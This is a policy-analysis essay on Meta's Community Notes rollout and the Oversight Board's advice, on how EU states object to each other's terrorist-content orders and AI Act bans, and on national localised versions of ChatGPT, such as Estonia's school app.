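No one specifies in advance what the algorithm's axis represents. Wojcik and colleagues developed the algorithm on ratings from American users, whose disagreements often follow party lines, but the axis could represent a different division in other countries. An expert told the Oversight Board that even in a country with a clear split between liberals and conservatives, volunteers might rate notes according to whether the post contains a meme or supports a particular footballer. If they were divided over the footballer, the algorithm would look for agreement between his fans and his critics instead of between liberals and conservatives.

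### A note that passes while a minority rejects it

Suppose a country has two parties, the Reds and the Blues, and one in ten people belongs to an ethnic minority that splits its vote evenly between them. Most disputes over earlier notes were about party politics, so the algorithm has learned a party axis, with Reds at +1 and Blues at -1. For simplicity, assume that μ is 0.4, that every rater is equally generous (so i_u is 0), and that the system publishes any note with an i_n of at least 0.4. These numbers are invented, and the real system has further refinements.

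If every Red rates a note helpful and every Blue rates it unhelpful, the values that fit are

*Reds: 0.4 + i_n + f_n = 1*

*Blues: 0.4 + i_n − f_n = 0*

This gives an f_n of 0.5 and an i_n of only 0.1, so the note stays hidden. The result would be the same if Reds outnumbered Blues nine to one, which makes this method much better than a majority vote.

Now suppose a member of the minority posts a video of police evicting families from a village. Someone proposes a note claiming that the families had settled there illegally, which is false. A hundred volunteers rate it:

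| Raters | Number | Rated the note helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Reds, ethnic majority | 45 | 45 |
| Reds, ethnic minority | 5 | 0 |
| Blues, ethnic majority | 45 | 45 |
| Blues, ethnic minority | 5 | 0 |

Reds and Blues each give the note an average rating of 0.9, although every minority rater rejected it. The best fit is therefore an f_n of 0 and an i_n of 0.5, and the note appears under the video as one that people who usually disagree have agreed on.

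If the algorithm had learned an ethnic axis instead, with the majority at +1 and the minority at -1, the same hundred ratings would give the note an i_n of 0.1, and the note would stay hidden. A model with both axes would also give it 0.1. Experts told the Board there was no technical reason the algorithm couldn't use several axes.

More axes would protect the minority here, but they would also give more groups the power to block a note. The ratings would look the same if the families really had settled illegally and the minority rejected the note out of loyalty. Somebody would have to check the land records to tell the difference, much as outside doctors would have to review scans on which two hospitals disagree.

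A group of South Asian organisations gave the Board some evidence that majorities had dominated notes about India on X. The Board found the risk plausible enough for Meta to investigate, but could not tell from this limited example how widespread the problem was.

### Seven reasons to hold back

The Board identified seven conditions that should make Meta delay notes or leave a country out:

| Condition in the country | The Board's advice |
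|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Leave out until Meta shows that contributors are safe |
| Major election, with risks Meta's safeguards can't handle | Don't launch before or during it |
| History of large disinformation networks | Leave out at first |
| Crisis or long conflict | Don't launch |
| Languages that Meta can't properly support | Delay |
| Violent divisions that don't fit one axis | Use extreme caution |
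| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Leave out |

Under a repressive government, the main danger is to the volunteers. Notes don't show their writers' names, but Meta holds records of who wrote and rated them, and the police might demand those records or infer a writer's identity. The Oversight Board wants Meta to test its privacy protections against attacks a state could mount, and to adopt a clear policy on police requests. It also recognised that people in such countries could use notes to contradict official lies, if it were safe to do so.

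Disinformation networks could exploit the algorithm because it treats agreement between raters who used to disagree as a sign of quality. A network could have its accounts disagree about football for a month and then agree about an election. The Board cites research on X's system which found that bad-faith raters could suppress helpful notes even if they made up only 5–20% of all raters. Meta told the Board that it had not detected any coordinated manipulation so far.

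In a war, armed groups have strong reasons to manipulate ratings, and people under fire may be unable to take part. Two dominant groups could also agree on a note that incites violence against a third. Meta told the Board that it had no provisions for changing or suspending notes during a crisis.

The Board is less worried about elections where the press is free and people can speak without fear. Elsewhere, misleading notes could misinform voters, and accurate ones could arrive after the polls close.

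Language limits how many volunteers can read a note, and it may also affect how they rate it. The "helpful" button may have a slightly different meaning in translation, and people in different countries may differ in when they press it. The algorithm would then learn from ratings that don't mean what its designers assumed. Where high costs or government shutdowns restrict internet access, a small and unrepresentative group can end up rating everything.

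### Harms that notes cause and harms they fail to prevent

The Board advises Meta to give more weight to harms that notes could create than to harms they might fail to prevent. A note could expose its writer to the secret police or stir up hatred of a minority, while a false rumour might spread because no note appears in time. The Board does not treat this as an absolute rule and accepts that several moderate risks together may justify leaving a country out.

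This makes sense if notes add to whatever protection a country already has, but Meta plans to end fact-checking in the countries where it fully launches notes. If the volunteers miss a rumour that fact-checkers would have caught, the launch has made people worse off. Under the Board's weighting, this would probably still count as a failure to prevent harm. Meta had not asked the Board to compare the two systems, and the Board made no recommendation on whether to keep fact-checking.

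The Board's other general advice is to expand in stages, starting in political, linguistic and information environments similar to those where Meta already has data. Meta would then be less likely to face unexpected problems, and could correct mistakes before introducing notes in countries where they might lead to violence.

The drawback is that tests in similar places reveal least about the places that are different. If notes worked well in Australia, Meta would still know little about how they would work in Ethiopia. It could partly solve this problem by changing one thing at a time. Canadians divide by language as well as by party, and notes already work in both English and French, so Canada would be a fairly safe place to test whether the algorithm can handle a second division.

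### How well notes have worked so far

Meta gave the Oversight Board only some summary figures, in confidence, so the published evidence is mostly about X. One study that the Board cites found that 8.3% of the notes proposed on X between January 2021 and January 2025 were published, while 87.7% were still waiting for more ratings. In another study, 74% of the misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate note never displayed it. Meta reported a publication rate of about 6% in September 2025.

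Estimates of the delay vary widely. The studies in the Board's opinion give averages of 26 hours and 65.7 hours. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports 15 hours. DDIA (2025), a research institute that studies online information in the Americas, told the Board that the average had fallen from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. The studies cover different periods and don't all measure the delay from the same starting point, and a few notes that take months can raise an average. But even 15 hours is late, because a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by then.

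The delay matters most in an emergency. After the killing of three children in Southport in 2024, false claims about the attack helped start riots across Britain. Five prominent accounts that spread false information on X published 1,060 posts at the height of the riots, and only one of those posts received a note. In *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, Ayalew and O'Sullivan cite the think tank Demos's finding that notes were largely invisible to users at the time.

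DDIA found that notes in other languages lagged behind those in English overall, and several other submissions to the Board presented evidence that volunteers were much less likely to rate them or agree to publish them. This may be partly because those languages have fewer volunteers, in which case recruiting more would help.

Meta had published about 900 Community Notes in September 2025, and Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)* put the total at over 2,000 by the end of that month. A year later, Meta had published more than 50,000 notes and had 1.4 million registered contributors.

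*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares the 50,000 notes with more than 49 million posts that carried fact-checking labels in the EU in 2025. This exaggerates the difference in human effort, because Meta's software copies one fact-check onto every matching post it finds. For readers, though, the number of labelled posts matters more. Meta can now add a note to nearly identical posts too, but only if enough volunteers agree.

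Meta told Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, that notes now appear on twice as many American posts a day as fact-checks used to. This is difficult to verify because there seems to be no public figure for the old American programme. Mantzarlis instead looked at Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, and found notes on only 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% for X. Meta's volunteers may be correcting many posts, but mostly not the ones the AFP bureau chose to check.

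Corrections also vary by country, because an American note is visible only where Meta has fully launched Community Notes. A false post about vaccines can therefore carry a correction in Texas but none in Mexico. Mündges adds that Meta discourages fact-checkers from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country.

### The case for notes

The best argument for notes is that they add information without hiding anything. A mistaken note leaves the original post in view, whereas a fact-checker's mistaken "false" rating can reduce the post's audience. The Board thought notes were a proportionate response to misleading posts that aren't dangerous enough to remove.

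Notes also seem to affect what people believe and share. Wojcik and colleagues randomly showed some Twitter users a note with a post, and those users were less likely to believe the post's misleading claim. The effect was about the same size as in large studies of professional fact-checks. People who saw notes on Twitter itself were also less likely to share the posts. Some research suggests that readers trust notes more than warnings from fact-checkers.

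Fact-checking has serious gaps too. In an earlier opinion, the Board found that fact-checkers never reviewed the overwhelming majority of posts in their queues, and some countries and languages have few fact-checkers or none. Volunteers can also correct politicians. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes from the month before the American midterm elections. About a quarter were about politics and some debunked politicians' claims, though many offered opinions or unnecessary context.

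These are good reasons to have notes, but weaker reasons to end fact-checking. Volunteers need sources to cite, and one study found that fact-checking organisations were the third most common source in X's notes worldwide. If Meta stops paying fact-checkers in a country with few other reliable media, the notes there may get worse.

### What Meta has done since

Meta replied in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated on 5 June 2026, that it was implementing the Board's advice "in part". The Board had asked for a report every six months on Meta's criteria and how it applied them to each country. Meta said it intended to update the Board on "any criteria we consider" and would discuss the format later. It acknowledged that it should not expand in a country until it had dealt with the risk of notes causing harm there, but added that this guidance might not be absolute.

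On 9 September Meta began a test in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, from Mexico to Argentina. The test left out Brazil, Meta's largest market in the region, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). People in the test countries can sign up as contributors, but the public sees no notes and fact-checking continues. Meta's page on the programme, *Community Notes*, says the company will consider publishing notes and moving away from fact-checking there once it is confident that the system works.

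A test without public notes follows the Board's advice in one important way, since a bad note can't mislead or endanger people who never see it, but it doesn't remove the risk to contributors. The list includes Nicaragua, whose government has shut down thousands of civil society organisations, and a Nicaraguan who signs up gives Meta a record of their political opinions even if no note is published.

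The Oversight Board (2026) responded the next day that some of the test countries certainly had the risk factors it had described. It had not yet received Meta's first report on criteria. It also urged Meta to release data from the United States before expanding and not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

Meta had told the Board that it planned to publish the same kinds of data as X, including the text of every note and its ratings. By 4 November it was still publishing only a page of about 40 recent notes. It declined to discuss its plans with Mantzarlis, who had to collect the other notes from a data feed behind the page. Without the ratings, outsiders cannot work out which axis Meta's algorithm has learned in the United States, and the same would be true in Peru.

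Meta also hasn't said what would count as success. Mündges asks what share of notes Meta would have to publish, how quickly, and what result would persuade it to keep fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries. He works for a network of European fact-checkers, some of whom Meta pays, so he has an interest in the answer. His questions are still reasonable, because a company that sets its standard after seeing the results can choose one it has already met.

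### Who decides

Jahangir points out that Meta has no obligation to follow the Board's advisory opinion, although by December 2025 it had committed to implementing, or exploring whether it could implement, 80% of the Board's recommendations. Meta decides where to launch notes, when a test has succeeded and whether to end fact-checking.

The affected countries have no vote in this process. The Board invited public comments and received 23. Eight came from the United States and Canada, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and none from sub-Saharan Africa, though some Africans joined its discussions. LatamChequea (2025) warned in its comment that notes on X arrived too late for most readers. After Meta announced the test, the network's 47 fact-checking organisations asked the company to keep independent fact-checking alongside notes, but could not require it to. Meta has somewhat less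 freedom in the EU, where its commitments on disinformation are now subject to annual audits.

Requiring the consent of a local panel that includes journalists and representatives of minorities, and letting it see the test results, might protect people better than giving their government a vote. A president who relies on false rumours might welcome the removal of fact-checkers. At present, Peruvian volunteers can keep a note from appearing by rating it unhelpful, but they have no vote on whether the fact-checkers stay.

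## Two EU procedures for objecting to another country's correction

Two laws let EU countries formally object to some of each other's corrections. Under a law on terrorist content, one member state can have a post taken down across the Union, and under the AI Act, one state's ban on a faulty system can be extended to the rest of it. A state whose objection fails can't keep the post or system available within its own borders.

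### A removal order that applies in 27 countries

*Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) lets an authority in any member state order a website or social network to take down terrorist content throughout the EU. Suppose a Danish journalist uses a platform based in Ireland to post footage of an attack, and a Spanish authority decides that the post glorifies terrorism. If the platform receives the authority's removal order at 10 am on Monday, it must delete the post or block it in every member state by 11 am. If the authority has never sent this platform an order, it must explain the procedure at least 12 hours before sending one, except in an emergency.

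The Spanish authority must send a copy to its Irish counterpart at the same time. The Irish authority can review the order on its own initiative within 72 hours, by 10 am on Thursday. The platform also has 48 hours from receiving the order to request a review, and the Irish authority must decide within 72 hours of that request. If the platform uses the full 48 hours, the decision is due by 10 am on Saturday. The post stays down during any review.

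The journalist can demand a review too. Her 48 hours begin only when the platform gives her, at her request, the reasons for the removal or a copy of the order. Spain can forbid the platform to tell her anything for up to six weeks on grounds of public security, and then for up to another six.

The Irish authority can annul the order only if it seriously or manifestly infringes the regulation or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The regulation exempts journalism, research, art and polemical views in public debate, so the authority could probably annul an order against ordinary news reporting. But a borderline order would stand, for example if the Irish reviewer would have left the post up but can see why a Spanish official took it as praise for the attackers.

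If Ireland annuls the order, the order loses its legal effect in every country, including Spain. The platform must restore the post immediately, unless its own rules forbid it.

Denmark has no part in this review, although the journalist lives there and most of her readers may too. She can ask Ireland for a review or challenge the order in a Spanish court. In this review, only the state where the platform has its main EU office or legal representative can annul the order, so countries that host big platforms have far more say than the rest, regardless of whom the post affects.

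### How often states have used the power

As far as the European Commission knew, no state used its power to review another's removal order in the first year and a half, and nobody challenged an order in court. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) counted at least 349 removal orders up to the end of 2023. Germany issued 249 of them, all after the Hamas attack on Israel that October, Spain issued 62, and France, Austria, Czechia and Romania issued the other 38. Platforms missed the one-hour deadline in ten cases.

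Some of the early orders had no one to review them. Spain issued its first two in April 2023. One targeted a document on Telegram that praised right-wing attacks, and the other targeted a video of Islamic State fighters on the Internet Archive. Neither Telegram nor the Internet Archive had an office or a legal representative in the EU at the time, so Spain had no host country to send a copy to. Both removed the material within an hour.

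Member states were also slow to set up the authorities the regulation requires, so in January 2023 the European Commission began legal proceedings against 22 of them.

States now use the orders much more often. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) cites a new Commission evaluation that counted more than 3,400 orders between July 2023 and October 2026. As of April 2025, the content had come down in 92% of cases.

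The best evidence on reviews comes from *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), for which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 62 people, including officials who issue or review orders, platform staff and outside experts. By then some authorities had begun to review orders, and a few said they checked every one they received. Others treated reviews as spot checks, or thought they had to review an order only when a platform or user asked. None of the officials who had reviewed an order, or had one reviewed, knew of a case in which the reviewing state annulled the order. FRA also looked for court challenges in all 27 member states and found none up to the end of 2024.

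The interviews covered only some countries, and FRA does not claim that they represent the whole EU. An annulment could have happened in another country or after the interviews. But if reviewing states were regularly annulling orders, some of these officials would probably have heard about it.

### Good orders or a weak check

Officials who issue the orders attribute the lack of annulments to targeting only obvious terrorist content. The Dutch evidence gives this some support. *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), by the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, WODC, found that several people normally assess each item and explicitly consider freedom of expression. The Dutch authority estimates that it drops about three quarters of the content it flags because the material is in a grey area or already offline. The evaluation found no sign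 of systematic over-removal.

WODC notes that nobody had objected to a Dutch order or appealed against one, so no court had examined how the authority interprets the law. The finding that the orders are good therefore rests largely on documents and on interviews with people involved in the system.

FRA's interviews also give reasons to doubt that the review is an independent check. One official responsible for reviews admitted to not always opening the file, because it was "a matter of trust between states in Europe". Some reviewers considered their foreign colleagues' expertise a sufficient guarantee.

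Platforms have little reason to fill the gap. They can object to an order only after obeying it, and a platform that persistently misses the deadline risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. FRA found that smaller platforms in particular tend to defer to the authorities. An expert it interviewed described a loophole in which officials expect the platform to check the order while the platform trusts the officials.

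Users may not know that they have anything to contest. Some platforms replace a post with a vague label or send a notice that is easy to miss, and some may not tell the user at all. A user who finds out might have to go to court in another country and in a foreign language. By the time she wins, a post about last week's protest may no longer matter. Many people could reasonably give up, even if the order was wrong.

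The absence of annulments is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many orders the reviewers read carefully. If they had read 30 randomly chosen orders carefully and found no serious flaws, as many as 10% of all orders could still be seriously flawed, because at that rate a sample of 30 would contain no flawed orders about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). If they had read 300 and found none, a rate much above 1% would be unlikely. States have to publish how many orders they scrutinise each year, but that number could include orders that reviewers only glanced at.

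Even a careful reviewer could miss unequal enforcement. FRA found that moderation by authorities and platforms can fall disproportionately on Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less attention. Each order against a jihadist video may be correct, and a reviewer who reads them one at a time will approve them all without seeing the far-right content for which no authority issued an order.

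The review also covers only a small part of what authorities do. They often send a referral instead of an order, which points out a post and leaves the platform to decide whether it breaks the platform's own rules. The Brussels Times reports almost 190,000 referrals, about 56 for every order. In Germany, orders fell from 482 in 2024 to 245 in 2025 because platforms were removing more content after a referral, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026).

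Referrals are voluntary, but a platform that ignores one may then receive a removal order. Two final orders within a year can be enough for the host state to require extra measures against terrorist content, so a cautious platform may prefer to delete the post after the referral. If it does, no order is issued, so no other state receives a copy or has anything to annul.

On this evidence, I think most orders are probably sound, since authorities seem to pick clear cases, but there is no evidence yet that the review could catch a bad one. A better test would give independent lawyers a random sample of past orders without telling them which country issued each one. This would cost little, because platforms have to keep the removed content for six months.

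Other countries are mostly accepting the judgement of Germany and the Netherlands, which together issued nearly two thirds of the EU's orders in 2024 and 2025. Germany issued 727 and the Dutch authority about 330. WODC puts the Dutch share at around 20%, which implies an EU total of roughly 1,650. The two countries' reading of "glorification", a word that FRA found hard for authorities to apply, has therefore had the most influence on what people in the other 25 member states can see.

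### A faulty hiring tool under the AI Act

The AI Act's procedure covers whole AI systems rather than single posts, and it takes months rather than hours. Articles 79 to 82 apply when a national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale in its country, finds a dangerous AI system that is also in use elsewhere in the EU.

Suppose a Spanish company sells a program that scores job applications, and employers in every member state use it. In early 2028 the Dutch authority finds that the program gives lower scores to people with career gaps, most of whom are mothers. The Act treats hiring tools as high-risk and requires their makers to look for bias in the data and reduce it, but it sets no limit on the difference in scores. The Dutch authority decides that a difference of five points out of 100 is unacceptable.

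The Dutch authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the program, and can give it at most 15 working days to do so. Since the fault isn't confined to the Netherlands, the authority also informs the Commission and the other member states. The company must then take appropriate corrective action for every affected copy it has supplied in the EU.

If the company cooperates, the matter can end there. It retrains the program until the gap is below five points and sends the new version to all its customers. Employers in Poland now use a program that meets a Dutch threshold, although the Polish authority may never have considered whether five points was the right limit. The Polish authority was told about the correction, but the formal period for objections never begins because there is no ban to object to. A correction therefore spreads to other countries with less outside scrutiny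 when the company accepts it than when the company fights it.

If the company refuses, the Dutch authority must take provisional measures, such as banning the program in the Netherlands, and notify the Commission and the other member states. The notice must describe the fault, the risk and the company's arguments. If it arrives on 1 March, the other states and the Commission have three months, until 1 June, to object. If none objects, the ban counts as justified under the Act, and every member state must ensure appropriate restrictions on its own market.

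If the Czech authority objects in May, the Commission consults the Dutch authority and the company, and must decide by 1 September, six months after the notice. Until then the Dutch ban applies only in the Netherlands, and Czech employers can keep using the program unless their own authority acts. If the Commission finds the ban justified, all member states, including Czechia, must restrict the program. If it finds the ban unjustified, the Netherlands must lift it.

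The deadlines are shorter for practices that the Act prohibits. If the program also guessed applicants' emotions from video interviews, the Dutch authority could treat this as a banned use of emotion recognition at work. Other states would then have 30 days to object, and the Commission would have 60 days from the notice to decide.

The company might reply that its program isn't high-risk because it only tidies up applications before a person reads them. Article 80 lets the authority test that claim. If the claim is wrong, the company must make the program comply with the high-risk rules throughout the EU. If it doesn't, the same procedure follows, which can lead to a ban and objections from other countries.

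Article 82 applies when a high-risk system complies with every rule but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or some other public interest. Because no rule has been broken, the authority has more room to apply its own values. The company must still make the correction across the EU. The Commission reviews the national measure even if no other state complains, but the article sets no deadline for its decision.

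The Act relies on silence even more than the terrorist-content rules do. A small country with a handful of AI specialists would have three months to assess a program that another country has investigated, and it might not have access to the same test data. If it says nothing, the law treats its silence as approval, whether it agrees with the ban or didn't have time to look.

### What applies now

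The hiring example is set in 2028 because the relevant requirements don't apply yet. Amendments to the AI Act in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring, which now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as toys, apply from 2 August 2028. The amendments do not seem to have changed the steps or deadlines for objecting.

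The procedure has applied since 2 August 2026. For now, authorities can use it mainly against prohibited practices and against failures of transparency, such as a chatbot that doesn't tell people they are talking to a machine. Since this month, the prohibited practices have included AI tools that digitally undress people.

The Commission does not appear to have published a decision on any objection. That is unsurprising after four months, especially with the high-risk rules postponed, and is not yet evidence of whether the procedure works. The EU has used similar procedures for ordinary products for many years, and the Commission has ruled on national bans of unsafe machines. But it is harder to agree on how much bias a hiring program may show than on whether a saw needs a guard.

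Another 2026 change, more important for the chatbots in earlier cases, applies when the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Supervision then usually passes from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office, with exceptions that include systems used by the police and border guards. A Dutch official who found a fault in ChatGPT would therefore probably have to take it to the AI Office instead of banning the chatbot and notifying the other states.

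This would make corrections to the biggest chatbots more uniform, and one well-staffed office may understand those chatbots better than 27 small offices would. It would also remove the stage at which one national authority can formally disagree with another's ban.

### Objecting and opting out

The two procedures differ in most of their details:

| | Terrorist-content order | Ban under Article 79 of the AI Act |
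|---|---|---|
| Who can object | The host state; the platform or user can make it review the order | Any other member state or the Commission |
| Grounds | Serious or manifest infringement of the regulation or the Charter | Disagreement with the measure; the Commission decides if it is justified |
| Time to object | 72 hours for the host state, 48 for the platform or user to request a review | Three months, or 30 days for prohibited practices |
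| Time to decide | 72 hours from a request | Six months from the notice, or 60 days for prohibited practices |
| In the meantime | The content is down across the EU | The ban applies only in the state that imposed it |
| If the objection succeeds | The order lapses everywhere | The state must lift its ban |
| If it fails | The content stays down everywhere | Every state must restrict the system |

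It makes sense that the two procedures differ in what happens while other countries consider the correction. A video that calls for an attack can do harm within hours, so it would be dangerous to wait for 26 other countries to comment. A hiring program does harm more slowly, and the country that found the fault can protect its own people while the others consider the evidence. But mothers in Czechia may go on losing interviews for six months because of a fault the Dutch authority has already found.

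People affected by a correction have more power under the terrorist-content rules than under the AI Act, at least in law. The Danish journalist can force the Irish authority to review the order. Under the AI Act, a person can complain to an authority about a faulty system, and the company can defend itself before the authority and in court. But neither can make the Commission review a ban if no state objects and the Commission sees no problem.

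Both procedures give a state the right to reopen a decision for everyone, but not to opt out of it. Ireland can't keep the journalist's post visible to Irish readers without also restoring it in Spain. If the Commission rejects Czechia's objection to the Dutch ban on the hiring program, Czechia has to act against the program too, even though it considers the program acceptable. Czechia could challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, but a challenge doesn't normally suspend the decision.

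Unlike these states, a hospital in a federated network can opt out of a correction, because keeping its own model doesn't make the other hospitals worse off. An EU country's refusal would affect other countries. If Ireland opted out of an order, people in Spain could reach the post with a VPN, and if Czechia opted out of the ban, a Dutch company could have its Czech office screen its applicants. The EU also wants companies to be able to sell the same product in every member state, which would be harder if each state could refuse the others' corrections.

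Requiring objectors to argue their case is also useful because, if they turn out to be right, everyone benefits, including people in the country that made the mistake. A state with an opt-out can refuse without giving reasons. Under these procedures, Ireland has to explain in writing why the order seriously breaks the law, and the Commission has to decide whether the Dutch evidence justifies the ban.

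The weakness is that an objection works only against an error the law recognises. Suppose the Dutch and Czech authorities agree that the program scores mothers six points lower, and disagree only about whether that is tolerable. The Commission must still declare the ban justified or not, and one country ends up with a threshold it doesn't want. An opt-out would respect both authorities' views, but it would leave Czech mothers with less protection, and they may disagree with their authority.

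The EU allows some national differences, but it settles them in advance. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a member state could keep using a system for those purposes after the EU had banned it from the market. This exemption covers some of the uses that citizens might most want another country to be able to stop.

### Why most countries could not use these procedures

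When Ireland reviews a Spanish order, both countries apply the same regulation and the same Charter. The definition of terrorist content refers to offences in a common EU directive. If the two countries disagree about what the law means, the EU Court of Justice can decide, and both have agreed by treaty to accept its ruling. The Commission can order the Netherlands to lift a ban because the Netherlands has also agreed to give it that power.

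Suppose Turkey orders a platform in Ireland to remove a journalist's post worldwide. The Irish authority could test the order against the EU Charter, but Turkey isn't bound by the Charter and could reasonably object to its use. If Ireland tested the order against Turkish law instead, it would have to enforce a definition of terrorism that it had no part in writing. The two governments haven't agreed to follow any one court's rulings on EU or Turkish law. The cases on worldwide removal showed that judges are wary of giving one country's rules effect in another, even when the harm is real.

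Shared institutions also make it easier to trust an order before anyone has checked it. The official who didn't always open the files suggested that an order from China or Russia might be treated differently. That is sensible, but it means the European system's speed depends partly on officials believing that their neighbours' authorities are competent and honest. A one-hour deadline would be much more dangerous between governments without that trust, because the post would come down before anyone could check whether the order was meant to silence a critic.

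EU countries still disagree despite their common rules. FRA found that reviewing authorities were unsure what criteria to use and disagreed about whose national interpretation should apply. Some of the reviewers are police or regulators with little training in fundamental rights. These 27 countries find this hard even with one regulation, one Charter and one final court, so a treaty in which two governments only promise to respect each other's decisions would probably achieve little.

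Some of the steps don't need a common court, though. If Brazil found a dangerous bias in a hiring program that Kenyan employers also used, it could send Kenya the evidence, the company's reply and the threshold it had applied, much as the Dutch authority does in the example. The company could keep the old version in case the correction was a mistake. Kenya would then test the program on its own applicants and decide whether to adopt the correction, so it would have an opt-out rather than a right to object. It would need people who could run the test, and if it judged wrongly, Kenyan applicants would bear the consequences and no Commission could overrule their government.

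## National versions of ChatGPT and retrained copies of open models

A country with no court or treaty to rely on can still change how a foreign chatbot treats its people. It can agree on a local version with the company that runs the chatbot. OpenAI, for example, now offers governments local versions of ChatGPT. A country can also download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and retrain its own copy. The best-known retrained copy comes from the American search company Perplexity, which in 2025 retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions it had avoided.

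### What OpenAI lets a country change

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published on 6 February, sets out how governments can adapt ChatGPT. The country gets a local layer on top of the model that everyone else uses. The limits come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave. Some limits are a global floor, while others cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT:

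| Rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| No help with severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance | Every deployment |
| No use for manipulation, large-scale exclusion or eroding civic participation | Every deployment |
| Protection of people's privacy when they use AI | Every deployment |
| Easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | OpenAI's consumer products |
| No local change to binding rules, including the rule on objectivity | OpenAI's consumer products |
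| Openness about important rules and about omitted content | OpenAI's consumer products |

The Model Spec also contains "root" rules, mostly prohibitions, which no customer can override.

OpenAI's minimum rules don't require objectivity, so a business that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's models can tell it to argue one side. OpenAI gives the example of a chatbot instructed to oppose affirmative action, and concedes that users may not know about the instruction. It encourages organisations with ChatGPT subscriptions, which would include a school system or a ministry, to follow the consumer rules but doesn't require them to. It reasons that the rules may not suit every organisation and that people can always open ordinary ChatGPT instead. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August, but the summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to these rules.

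### Estonia's school version

Estonia has the most developed national version. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* calls it the only high-school deployment in the world with prompts customised to a country's teaching and culture. If a student requests an essay about Greek gods, the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time, whereas ordinary ChatGPT simply writes it.

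Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using commercial AI tools for schoolwork, often to get a quick answer. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as asking students to explain their reasoning. The programme continuously tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it when it falls short. The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and directs students who show warning signs to Estonian support services.

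This is a good use of a local layer because Estonians decided what counts as good teaching in Estonia, and nobody elsewhere has to accept their view. Students there aren't bound by it either, since they can still get a finished essay from ordinary ChatGPT. By March 2026, about 7,700 of the 20,000 eligible students had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week, which is fewer than one in five eligible students.

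The University of Tartu is running a 12-month randomised trial of the app with Stanford University and OpenAI, and results are due later in 2026. AI Leap, the foundation in charge of the programme, says on its website that the university's Centre for Ethics has also assessed the programme's risks. The 12 risks include harm to the Estonian language and culture and unreliable technology, according to *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), an article in Estonia's teachers' newspaper, Õpetajate Leht. These checks are better than most national programmes can offer, but Tartu researchers helped to build the app and OpenAI helps to run the trial. The trial measures learning, so it won't show whether the Estonian version presents facts differently.

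### Who owns the Falkland Islands?

OpenAI promises that localisation in its consumer products can affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". This rule is much harder to apply to questions about a disputed territory than to questions about Greek gods.

Suppose OpenAI made an Argentine version of ChatGPT, and a student in Buenos Aires asked who owns the Falkland Islands. A fair short answer would include four facts. Britain governs the islands, Argentina claims them, nearly all the islanders who voted in a 2013 referendum chose to stay British, and Argentina rejects that vote. The Argentine version could depart from the global one in several ways:

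- It could call the islands the Islas Malvinas, as Spanish speakers normally do. This is a change of language, and the promise allows it.
- It could answer that the islands belong to Argentina and stop there. This changes the substance and breaks the promise.
- It could keep all four facts, but spend three paragraphs on Argentina's historical claim and half a sentence on the referendum. Every sentence would be true, but the balance would be different.

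The last change would be hard to prove, because nobody has agreed how long each part should be. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT should give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. But most Argentines accept their country's claim and most Britons don't, so the right length for each part depends on whose views are counted.

An outsider could test the promise by asking the Argentine and global versions the same question in Spanish. The language must be the same because models can change their answers with the language even when nobody has localised them. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) cites a test in which 15 of 17 chat models answered questions about Taiwan's sovereignty differently in Chinese and English. In another test, the Chinese model Kimi K3 passed all ten questions about Taiwan when they were written in the Traditional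 characters used there, but only one when they were written in the Simplified characters used in mainland China.

### When the law requires an omission

Suppose Argentina made it illegal to say that the islands are British. The Model Spec makes an exception for legal compliance, so a government that can't get facts removed by asking OpenAI may succeed by passing a law. OpenAI would have to tell the user, in each reply, what type of information it had left out and why. The student might read that ChatGPT had omitted information about the islands' status because Argentine law prohibits it.

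That notice is valuable because users could otherwise mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one. It helps less when the question is about a banned movement. If a voter asks what an outlawed separatist party wants, and ChatGPT replies that the law forbids it to describe the party's aims, the voter learns little except that the party is banned, and may only ever hear the government's description of it. A government could also forbid the notice, and OpenAI hasn't explained whether it would then break its promise or withdraw the product.

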